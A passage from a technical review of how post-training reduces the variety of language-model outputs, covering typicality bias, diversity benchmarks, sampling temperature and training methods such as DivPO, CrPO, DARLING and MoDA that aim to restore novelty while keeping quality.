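The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is 0.0057 for the whole text, so at β = 0.1 the exponent is only about 1.06. The bias could still have a large effect, because whole answers differ greatly in probability and the objective amplifies this preference like any other. At β = 0.1, it raises odds of 1.42 to the tenth power, which is about 33, so an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would become about 33 times as likely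 relative to that rival as it was before training.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared the choices in four preference datasets with the probabilities that five base models gave to the same answers. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs. The pairs were not matched for quality, so some of the agreement may only show that good answers are more probable. Agreement was similar in the dataset that GPT-4 had judged, so replacing human raters with a model might not remove the bias.

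*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, and that the effect persists as the amount of preference data grows. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's outputs and can leave them less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

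### Asking for several answers at once

The method that gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. This should produce more variety because a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt, and the most likely response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list, rather than the most typical joke it would give if asked for one.

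The gains were substantial on 2025 models. Averaged over models, diversity (measured by embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 100) rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Quality, as scored by another model, fell slightly, by 2.8 points out of 100 for stories and about one point for poems and jokes. Human raters also found the outputs more varied.

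The most informative result comes from Tulu 3, a family of models with a published version from each stage of training. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 22.5 for diversity, and the version trained with DPO scored 5.3 with an ordinary prompt. With the new prompt, the DPO version scored about 15, roughly two thirds of the base model's score, without retraining. So at least in this case, preference training left much of the range in the model and mainly changed what the model produces in response to an ordinary prompt.

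It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Asking for five jokes in a list, without probabilities, raised the diversity of jokes to 58.8, although for poems and stories the list recovered only about three fifths of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8 per cent for the plain request and 87.2 per cent for the version with probabilities. With a small Llama model, the version with probabilities did better, at 93.8 per cent against 92.4 per cent.

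One result in the original paper supports asking for probabilities. When its researchers asked GPT-4.1 to name US states, the stated probabilities matched their reference distribution, a stand-in for what the model had learned from its training data, much more closely than single answers or plain lists did. That would help someone who wants to simulate how often people say things, but a novelist who wants ideas could probably just ask for a list.

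### When the optimisation fails

The effects described so far would occur even if training worked as intended. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe a collapse caused by how training updates pass through the network. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four driving decisions by how serious the consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the model put the best decision first 99.5 per cent of the time. But when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" almost endlessly.

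A shift in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes just before it assigns probabilities to tokens, caused the collapse. Training had moved these states in nearly the same direction for good and bad answers. A ranking objective depends only on differences between answers, so it barely penalizes a shift common to both, and the shift can keep growing. Eventually it raised the probability of one token above all the others. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of equal size did not.

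*ECHO* reports the collapse in 14 of the 17 base models tested, but these runs used an objective that scores answers by their average probability per token. Standard DPO also produced a shift, but the model kept writing normally even after three times as much training. The collapse is therefore a risk of some preference methods and can't explain the ordinary loss of variety. It also differs from the other cases because the one output that remains is useless. The paper reports that hiding the shift from the objective and penalising its size prevented the collapse in the four models tested.

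### Matching the cure to the cause

A developer can partly separate these causes by experiment. If raising β on the same data restores variety, the objective was amplifying something in the ratings. If a rare answer scores as well as a common one but stays rare at every β, the imbalance comes from the starting model. If the trained model's outputs are much less varied than the formula predicts from the rewards and starting probabilities, the optimisation is probably at fault.

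Raising β can restore variety even when typicality bias caused the loss, but it can also bring back errors. In the example with three equally good answers, raising β from 0.1 to 1 mostly undoes the effect of the bias and returns the probabilities to about 57, 28 and 16 per cent. It also increases the subtle error that 30 per cent of raters preferred from 0.02 per cent of answers to 30 per cent. Removing the bias from the ratings would restore the original 50, 30 and 20 per cent and keep the error at 0.02 per cent. But someone would first have to work out how much of the raters' preference for familiar text is bias and how much is good judgement.

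## How much variety do trained models lose, and when?

The formula for ideal preference training predicts a narrower range of outputs, but not how much narrower a real model's range becomes after several stages of training. In 2024 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for one document and across documents. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found no meaningful difference when the model followed general instructions. Sonia Murthy and colleagues reported a loss of conceptual diversity the same year, and *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) described a similar narrowing in Llama 2. Later researchers have measured the loss at each stage of training and disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth having.

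### Trained models compared with people

NoveltyBench, the test in which Zhang and colleagues count distinct answers, has 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices (roll a twenty-sided die), facts with many right answers (name a capital city in Africa), creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, from which GPT-4o selected prompts that allow different answers.

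Out of ten answers, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Asked which car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that Zhang and colleagues print. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. They all worked or studied at one institution, so their answers probably understate how much people vary. The counts for models may also be less accurate than the classifier's 79 per cent accuracy suggested, since an appendix gives that accuracy as 71 per cent.

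Larger models were usually less varied than smaller ones in the same family. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion. The larger models did better when only one answer counted, but their performance relative to the smaller ones fell as the imagined user asked for more answers.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one model with eight people is difficult, because a person who likes the Honda Civic will recommend it every time, and the variety appears only across a population. The right amount of variety therefore depends on whether a model should answer like one adviser or like a crowd. Most people would want one adviser for medical advice but a crowd for a list of story ideas.

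Later papers, such as *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), have used NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts to score training methods. But all 20 models in the original test had already been post-trained, so its results show only how little variety trained models have. Measuring how much variety they lost requires a comparison with base models.

### Trained models compared with their own base models

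*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One had only supervised fine-tuning, one had DPO, and two went through longer training recipes, including Meta's own.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 7. The trained models were strongly biased toward 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the trained models were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least biased of the four. This looks like the amplification the theory predicts, since training exaggerated a bias the base model already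 had.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the trained models produced a more even spread but repeated numbers less often than chance would. Their most common result was a list with no repeats, which a random process would produce only about once in 650 tries. The base models' most common result was three repeats, the same as for a random process.

Such predictability is a disadvantage in games. In one test, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. Per 100 rounds, a perfectly unpredictable player would win about 71 more than it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 51 more than it lost, and the version with only supervised fine-tuning won 6 more. The other three versions lost between 30 and 38 more than they won.

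These tests have a correct distribution, so the lost variety can't be explained as the removal of bad answers. But they are far from creative work, and a short computer program would do better than any of the models. West and Potts therefore also ran a small poetry contest on four topics, with five short poems per topic from the base model and from each of two trained versions. On all four topics, human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original, but they never picked one as the most pleasant.

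### Which stage of training causes the loss?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a version after every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, school mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them.

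Olmo 3's two main lines are Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
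|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO, the only preference training here, removed less variety than supervised fine-tuning did in both lines. Much of the loss that people attribute to preference training may therefore happen before it begins. But the model in the Think line had little variety left to lose by the time DPO started, so the 4 per cent loss there doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

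Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explain the difference between the lines. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, while the Instruct line learned from several sources. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect of the data. The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, and its own fine-tuning recovered a median of 40 per cent of the diversity that model had lost. Some of that recovery might come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data.

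A third line, called RL-Zero, skips both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model much. They were also much less reliable, answering 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly, against 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

These averages combine tasks with very different losses. On PRISM, which covers contested questions of value, the Think line lost 78 per cent of its diversity. On stories, both lines lost about 63 per cent, but when another model compared their stories with the base model's, it chose theirs more than 97 per cent of the time. Most readers who want a single story would probably accept less variety in return for stories rated this highly, but an editor who wants sixteen different ones might not.

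All these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so its output at that setting is probably more varied than these figures show.

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies measure variety in wording and others measure variety in meaning. Over the course of the Think line's training, Karouzos and colleagues' score for variety of wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied, so a researcher who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training increased diversity.

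Another part comes from how a measure treats bad outputs. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, often scored lower on measures of variety that ignore quality. When they counted only outputs that were good enough, the same models were more varied than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning.

Both findings can be true of the same two models. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs. Ten work and 90 fail, each in a different way. A trained model also writes 100 programs. Eighty work, but in only 20 different ways, and the other 20 each fail in a different way.

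| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct programs | 100 | 40 |
| Distinct working programs | 10 | 20 |
| Share of working programs that are distinct | 100% | 25% |

Training has reduced the overall variety of the outputs and made any two working programs more likely to be the same, but it has also doubled the number of distinct working programs. That number is the relevant measure for someone who can test the programs and discard the failures, and it depends on how many samples they take. If the trained model can produce only 20 distinct working programs and the base model keeps producing ten new ones in every hundred attempts, the base model moves ahead after 200 attempts.

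Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by measuring diversity again among only the correct answers, on six tasks where answers can be checked. On the programming problems in HumanEval, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained, so nearly all of the lost variety was in wrong programs. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, 38 per cent remained. The share was 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and 83 per cent for IFEval, which tests instructions such as a required format. Discarding errors therefore explains most of the loss on some tasks and little of it on others. The same calculation for stories would need a judge of quality, and the result would depend on that judge's taste.

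*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to imitate, whereas the measures so far treat more variety as better. It uses the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two people's answers match 52 per cent of the time. If a model gives the popular answer 98 per cent of the time, two of its answers match about 96 per cent of the time. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives a ratio of about 1.85. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

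The researchers tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to 1. Once each model had been fine-tuned on more than about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, its typical ratio stayed within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. On a collection of programs written by people, two models started with too little variety and two with too much, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

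This is good evidence that language models can be as varied as people when they learn from enough varied data. It is consistent with the studies of preference training, because the method here was supervised fine-tuning on a sample of the target itself. It also fits the Olmo results, since a model that learns to imitate two other models will end up about as narrow as they are. But the ratio can also mislead, because a model that reversed the people's 60–40 split would score a perfect 1 while misrepresenting what most of them think.

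### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching from a repetitive model to a different one adds less variety than one would hope. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models, and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

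In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two visible groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained from Jiang and colleagues the answers of 43 of the models and had another model label each metaphor. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, and there were many rarer metaphors. The second group therefore mostly disappears, but the concentration on one idea is, if anything, more striking. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on 15 newer models, so it was a favourable example for showing a lack of variety.

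The more serious objection from Schaeffer and colleagues is that two answers to the same prompt will share a topic, a length and a style, which raises their similarity score even if their ideas differ. They found that answers with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues gave answers to unrelated prompts as a reference point, with a similarity of only about 0.11, but they now say that this figure shows the scale and is not a matched baseline.

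In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8, which is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The outputs are therefore alike, but a score of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of this than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

Neither group knows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might use that metaphor very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but suspected that a language model had written most of those they received.

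*Artificial Hivemind* also doesn't show how much of the sameness comes from post-training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or may have been trained on one another's outputs, and they leave the cause to future work. If much of the sameness comes from shared data, base models would have it too.

### What temperature can restore

A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Raising T above 1 is an easy way to add variety, but it makes every unlikely token more likely, whether or not the token makes sense.

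Suppose that at every step the most likely token has a 90 per cent probability, nine sensible alternatives share 9.99 per cent equally, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 per cent.

| Temperature | Likeliest token | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense | Chance of nonsense somewhere in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 81% | 19% | 0.2% | 17% |
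| 1.5 | 65% | 31% | 3% | 96% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 35% | practically 100% |

Each nonsensical token remains very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability soon exceeds that of the sensible ones. One bad token can also make the rest of the text worse, because the model predicts each new token from what it has already written.

To prevent this, programs often discard the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Both methods remove nonsense, but they can also remove sensible alternatives. Jiang and colleagues described a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9 as "maximally aggressive sampling", yet in the example above those settings would leave only the most likely token.

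They also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition became less common, but 81 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

A deeper limitation of temperature is that it never changes how the options rank by probability. If 7 is the most likely number at a temperature of 1, it is the most likely at every other temperature too. West and Potts used temperature to adjust for how widely each model spread its probability, and found that the trained models' bias persisted.

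Raising the sampling temperature can't reverse a strong collapse in variety. With the 60 to 40 split among raters, training at β = 0.1 turned even odds between the two answers into odds of about 58 to 1. If a single token decides between the answers, restoring the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 takes a temperature of 10. At that temperature, more than 99 per cent of tokens in the table's example would be nonsense. A modest increase can still be worthwhile, as Padmakumar and colleagues' results for OLMo-7B suggest.

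Image generators have similar controls. In 2018 Andrew Brock and colleagues described a truncation trick for BigGAN, a model that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Replacing any number too far from zero with a new random one makes the pictures look better but more alike.

Later generators build a picture in steps, and many use classifier-free guidance, a method by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it, and the program multiplies the difference by a number called the guidance scale. If the prediction for some quantity is 3 with the prompt and 1 without, a scale of 5 gives 1 + 5 × (3 − 1), or 11. Higher scales tend to produce pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less. Lowering the scale gives more variety but also more poor pictures, much as raising the temperature does for text.

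### Can a prompt recall the lost range?

Prompting lets a user ask for different ideas directly, which changing the temperature can't do, but simply asking for originality seems to achieve little. Zhang and colleagues told models in the system prompt to give each user a novel answer, and the number of distinct answers barely rose. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings became much more varied, and the share of the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

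Showing a model its earlier answers works better. When Zhang and colleagues kept the previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the eight people. So the models could still produce the missing answers, as the results for *Verbalized Sampling* also suggested. Karouzos and colleagues therefore seem to have gone too far in concluding that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse on their own. They had tested only one such change, switching off the Think models' written reasoning, which left diversity almost unchanged and made many answers worse.

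Training can also damage a model's ability to adopt another view when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday decisions between two reasonable values, such as personal independence and loyalty to a group. They trained copies of three models to favour one side and checked them throughout training. With an ordinary prompt, the supervised fine-tuned models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question.

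At first the models could answer from the other side when instructed to. As training went on, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all had this effect, and under DPO and RLHF it was worse when the KL penalty was weaker. The loss extended to topics not covered in training. It took longer to appear when the models answered in their own words than when they picked from options, so for a while a model that could no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it.

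Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still interpret the instruction when they failed to follow it. They showed each model a description of one side and asked which of two answers matched it. The models got worse at this about as quickly as they got worse at following the instruction, and in most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to pick the matching answer.

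Dierking and colleagues reversed the damage by briefly fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on recognition questions. The models could hardly follow the opposing side before, but their success at following either side on new questions rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while they mostly kept their trained default. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of question.

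The experiment used a deliberately one-sided signal, but developers train real products on many values at once, so the loss in those products may be much smaller. To detect that loss, developers would have to test whether a model can still argue for views it doesn't offer by default.

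## Can a model be trained for novelty and quality together?

Ordinary preference training rewards a model for good answers but gives no extra credit for good answers that the model rarely produces. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to add that credit by changing the pairs of answers the model learns from, the reward, or the examples the model imitates. Slocum and colleagues' separate weight for entropy has a similar aim, and Verbalized Sampling gets more variety without any training.

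Most of these methods make a model's outputs more varied, usually with some loss of quality. Whether they achieve anything new depends on what the original model could already do.

### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

A user can trade quality for diversity by raising the temperature. Suppose a model's stories score 8 for quality and 3 for diversity at a normal temperature, and 6 and 5 at a higher one. If a new training method produces stories that score 6 and 5, it has only moved the model along the same trade-off curve. It has improved the trade-off if the stories score 8 and 5 and the old model couldn't reach those scores at any temperature.

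One score for quality and one for diversity therefore can't show whether a method works. A better test is to run the old and new models at several settings and compare their diversity at equal quality. The old model's quality also matters, because a model that makes many avoidable mistakes can easily improve on both scores.

### Choosing a different winner

Developers often create the pairs of answers for DPO by sampling several answers to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and labeling the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but chooses the pairs differently. Its method, DivPO, takes the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

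The width of each band is a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. The simplest of several ways to define rarity is by the probability that the model gives to the answer.

Suppose a model suggests these five uses for an old bicycle wheel:

| Answer | Quality score | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Pan rack | 10 | 40% |
| Bean frame | 8 | 5% |
| Sundial | 6 | 1% |
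| "Decoration" | 3 | 20% |
| Boil it | 0 | 2% |

The scores cover a range of 10 points, so a width of 30 per cent puts answers with scores of 7 to 10 in the good band and answers with scores of 0 to 3 in the bad one. DivPO would choose these pairs:

| Band width | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Pan rack | Boil it |
| 30% | Bean frame | "Decoration" |
| 50% | Sundial | "Decoration" |

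With a band width of zero, DivPO picks the same pair as DPO, and training makes the most common good answer even more common. Wider bands favour rarer answers but accept lower quality, so the preferred answer's score falls from 10 to 8 and then to 6. In this example, the wider bands also stop penalising the worst answer, boiling the wheel, because the vague suggestion of decoration is more common and is penalised instead.

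Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking it for random characters with a first name, a city of birth and a job, in a fixed data format. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. They generated 10,000 characters with each model and counted the different names, cities and jobs as a share of valid outputs. This share averaged 24 per cent for the original model. With training on fresh samples from the model as it learned, DivPO raised the average to 54 per cent, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 9 per cent.

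The gain over the original model is larger than the difference between these percentages, because only 46 per cent of the original model's outputs were valid, against nearly all of the DivPO model's. In 10,000 attempts, the original therefore produced about 1,100 different values for each attribute, and the DivPO model about 5,400. Quality scores for the valid outputs hardly changed, but one randomly chosen name and job can't be much better than another.

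In a second task, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With a band width of 30 per cent, DivPO's answers were 74.6 per cent more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4 per cent lower for quality. Compared with the original model's answers, they were 13.6 per cent more varied and scored 39.6 per cent higher for quality, which looks like a movement of the curve. However, the researchers gave zero to any answer that didn't contain exactly five words, so part of the quality gain may come from the model following that instruction more often.

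The results for whole stories are less impressive. Each model supplied keywords for 16 stories per title, and the original Llama model then wrote a paragraph from each set of keywords.

| Source of the keywords | Quality score | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1609 | 766 |
| DPO | 0.1638 | 708 |
| DivPO, 10% | 0.1625 | 737 |
| DivPO, 20% | 0.1603 | 784 |
| DivPO, 30% | 0.1600 | 814 |
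| DivPO, 50% | 0.1528 | 921 |

None of these settings beats the original model in both columns. Linear interpolation between the 10 and 20 per cent settings gives about 771 different words at the original model's quality, less than 1 per cent more than the original model. On this test, DivPO is a convenient way to choose a balance between quality and variety, but there is little sign that it improves the trade-off. The scores come from a reward model and a count of words, so they can't show whether readers would find the stories better or more original.

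*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) mentions a newer DPO recipe by Vinay Samuel, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer that creates preference pairs using a base model and its post-trained version. The two models contrast naturally because base models tend to be more varied and post-trained models more reliable.

### Giving some pairs more weight

In 2025, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues proposed a different change, called diversified DPO. According to *Creative Preference Optimization*, it keeps the pairs but weights each one in the training objective by a diversity score for the preferred answer. The score is that answer's average embedding distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt.

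This can offset the tendency of preference training to exaggerate a small majority. Suppose raters compare a common answer with a rare one 100 times and prefer the common one 60 times. If the common answer has a diversity score of 0.3 and the rare one 0.9, the weighted totals are 60 × 0.3 = 18 and 40 × 0.9 = 36. An ideal model would learn to favour the rare answer by two to one. If raters had preferred the common answer 90 times, the totals would be 27 and 9, and the common answer would still win by three to one. So the weights can make the model favour a rare answer that many raters like, but not one that nearly all of them reject.

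*Creative Preference Optimization* (CrPO) extends this method to a weighted sum of four scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. The novelty score measures how widely an answer's words range in meaning, relative to other preferred answers to the same prompt. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under a separate model, and quality is a score from a reward model.

The data may matter as much as the formula. The researchers collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, each rated for creativity. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 42,058 English preference pairs made from these responses. Even with ordinary DPO, the trained models gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash, by the researchers' automatic measures. This is some of the best evidence that preference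 data need not narrow a model, and that preference training can amplify creativity if raters reward it.

CrPO increased novelty, diversity and surprise further, and each version did best on the measure it was trained for. Adding the quality score to training raised quality but lowered the other score targeted in training. In 320 blind human comparisons, the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines on creativity, while the version also trained for quality did slightly worse. These comparisons used only four prompts, all from a sentence-completion task.

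Sahu and colleagues later tested the CrPO version of Llama on stories, with another language model as judge. The CrPO version scored 0.51 for variety of plot structure, against 0.37 for the original. Average relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.09 out of 5, and average coherence fell from 3.69 to 3.45. A separate reward model for writing quality scored the CrPO stories slightly higher, so whether quality rose or fell depends on the measure.

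The CrPO researchers also noticed that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. Their dataset includes tests of malevolent creativity, which may have contributed. A quality score that ignores norms might not reflect this loss of acceptability.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Reinforcement learning lets a developer reward variety in the answers a model produces during training. In GRPO, a common form, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DARLING, a 2025 method, scores each answer by multiplying its quality by the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning.

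Suppose a model gives eight uses for a bicycle wheel. Five are pan racks (quality 9), two are bean frames (quality 8), and one is a sundial (quality 6). A pan rack differs from three of the other seven answers, so it scores 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9. A bean frame scores 8 × 6/7, or about 6.9, and the sundial scores the full 6. The average over all eight answers is about 4.9, so training makes the pan rack less likely and the other two uses more likely. A nonsensical answer with a quality of zero would score zero, however unusual it was.

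*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a training method that lets users request varied answers. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that differ only in a number, such as "You are role 1". Each answer earns a reward for quality and, if its quality passes a threshold, a second reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five. Users can later include the numbered roles to get a range of ideas, or leave them out to get a single answer.

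The researchers also trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with DivPO and with two versions of DARLING. These are their results on NoveltyBench, the test of distinct answers by Zhang and colleagues, with the model's written reasoning switched off:

| Model | Diversity | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| DARLING, with MoDA's training prompts | 0.281 | 5.24 |
| DARLING, following its original recipe | 0.335 | 4.00 |
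| DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 |

On this test, MoDA did best on both measures, and DivPO and one version of DARLING also improved on the original model in both. The two DARLING results differ considerably, which suggests that the choice of training prompts can matter as much as the choice of reward.

The result also doesn't hold in general. With written reasoning switched on, MoDA raised diversity on the same test from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. With another model, GLM-4-9B, quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. On a test where models propose ideas for scientific papers, MoDA hardly increased Qwen3-8B's diversity, and quality fell slightly.

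The threshold may be partly responsible, because it equals the lowest score among five answers from the original model plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. If the answers scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction were a half, the threshold would be 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4), or 3. An answer could then earn the diversity reward while scoring below the original model's average of 4. The separate reward for quality favors better answers, but it levels off as quality rises.

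Some kind of threshold still seems necessary. When *Forty Shades of Blue* rewarded diversity alone, the model became the most varied of all, but its accuracy on general tests collapsed when the numbered roles were in use. Adding the diversity and quality rewards together also reduced accuracy once diversity had a large enough weight.

The charts that show MoDA ahead of every other method are harder to interpret because they plot diversity measured with the numbered roles against accuracy on general tests measured without them. This comparison is useful to someone who plans to switch between the two modes, but it doesn't show whether the varied answers were good.

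In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. With the six roles, MoDA named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A measure of distinct answers would give these six the maximum score, although the model seems to have gone from repeating one book to favoring titles that contain "night".

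### Learning from mixed examples

Sahu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on varied example answers, which they made by combining a base model with its post-trained version. At each token, a program used the post-trained model for punctuation or when the choice was fairly clear, and the base model when many tokens were plausible. Special tags marked the text that came from the base model.

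They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on 12,000 of these answers to 4,000 writing prompts. The resulting model inserts the tags itself and writes more like a base model between the tags, so users no longer need to run two models. Versions trained on the same answers without tags generally scored lower on quality, which suggests that marking the more adventurous passages helps.

Sahu and colleagues tested the method on stories by five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, average embedding distance rose from 0.31 to 0.46, and the score for variety of plot structure rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Most of the diversity measures also rose for the other models. But a language model acting as judge scored the new stories lower on coherence and relevance for all five models. For Llama, relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. The reward model for writing quality again gave a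 different result, scoring the new stories higher for four of the five models.

Three human raters also compared the two versions of Llama on 50 story prompts. They judged the new model's stories more creative in 70.3 per cent of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4 per cent, though only the creativity result was statistically significant. They agreed about quality less often than chance would predict, so the researchers left those ratings out. The comparison therefore can't show whether quality changed.

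### The creative paradox

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to training a model on its own successes. Once a model has produced an original idea, the idea is no longer new to that model, and rewarding the idea makes the model more likely to repeat it. They call this the creative paradox. If a fresh metaphor for time earned a high enough reward, it could become as common in the model's answers as the metaphor of time as a river.

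To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B to produce answers that were good, different from one another, and different from a fixed set of the original model's answers. Their method, Diversified GRPO, adapts Chung and colleagues' idea to reinforcement learning. They then increased the number of answers per prompt during training from 8 to 64, which should have helped if direct training could keep finding new ideas.

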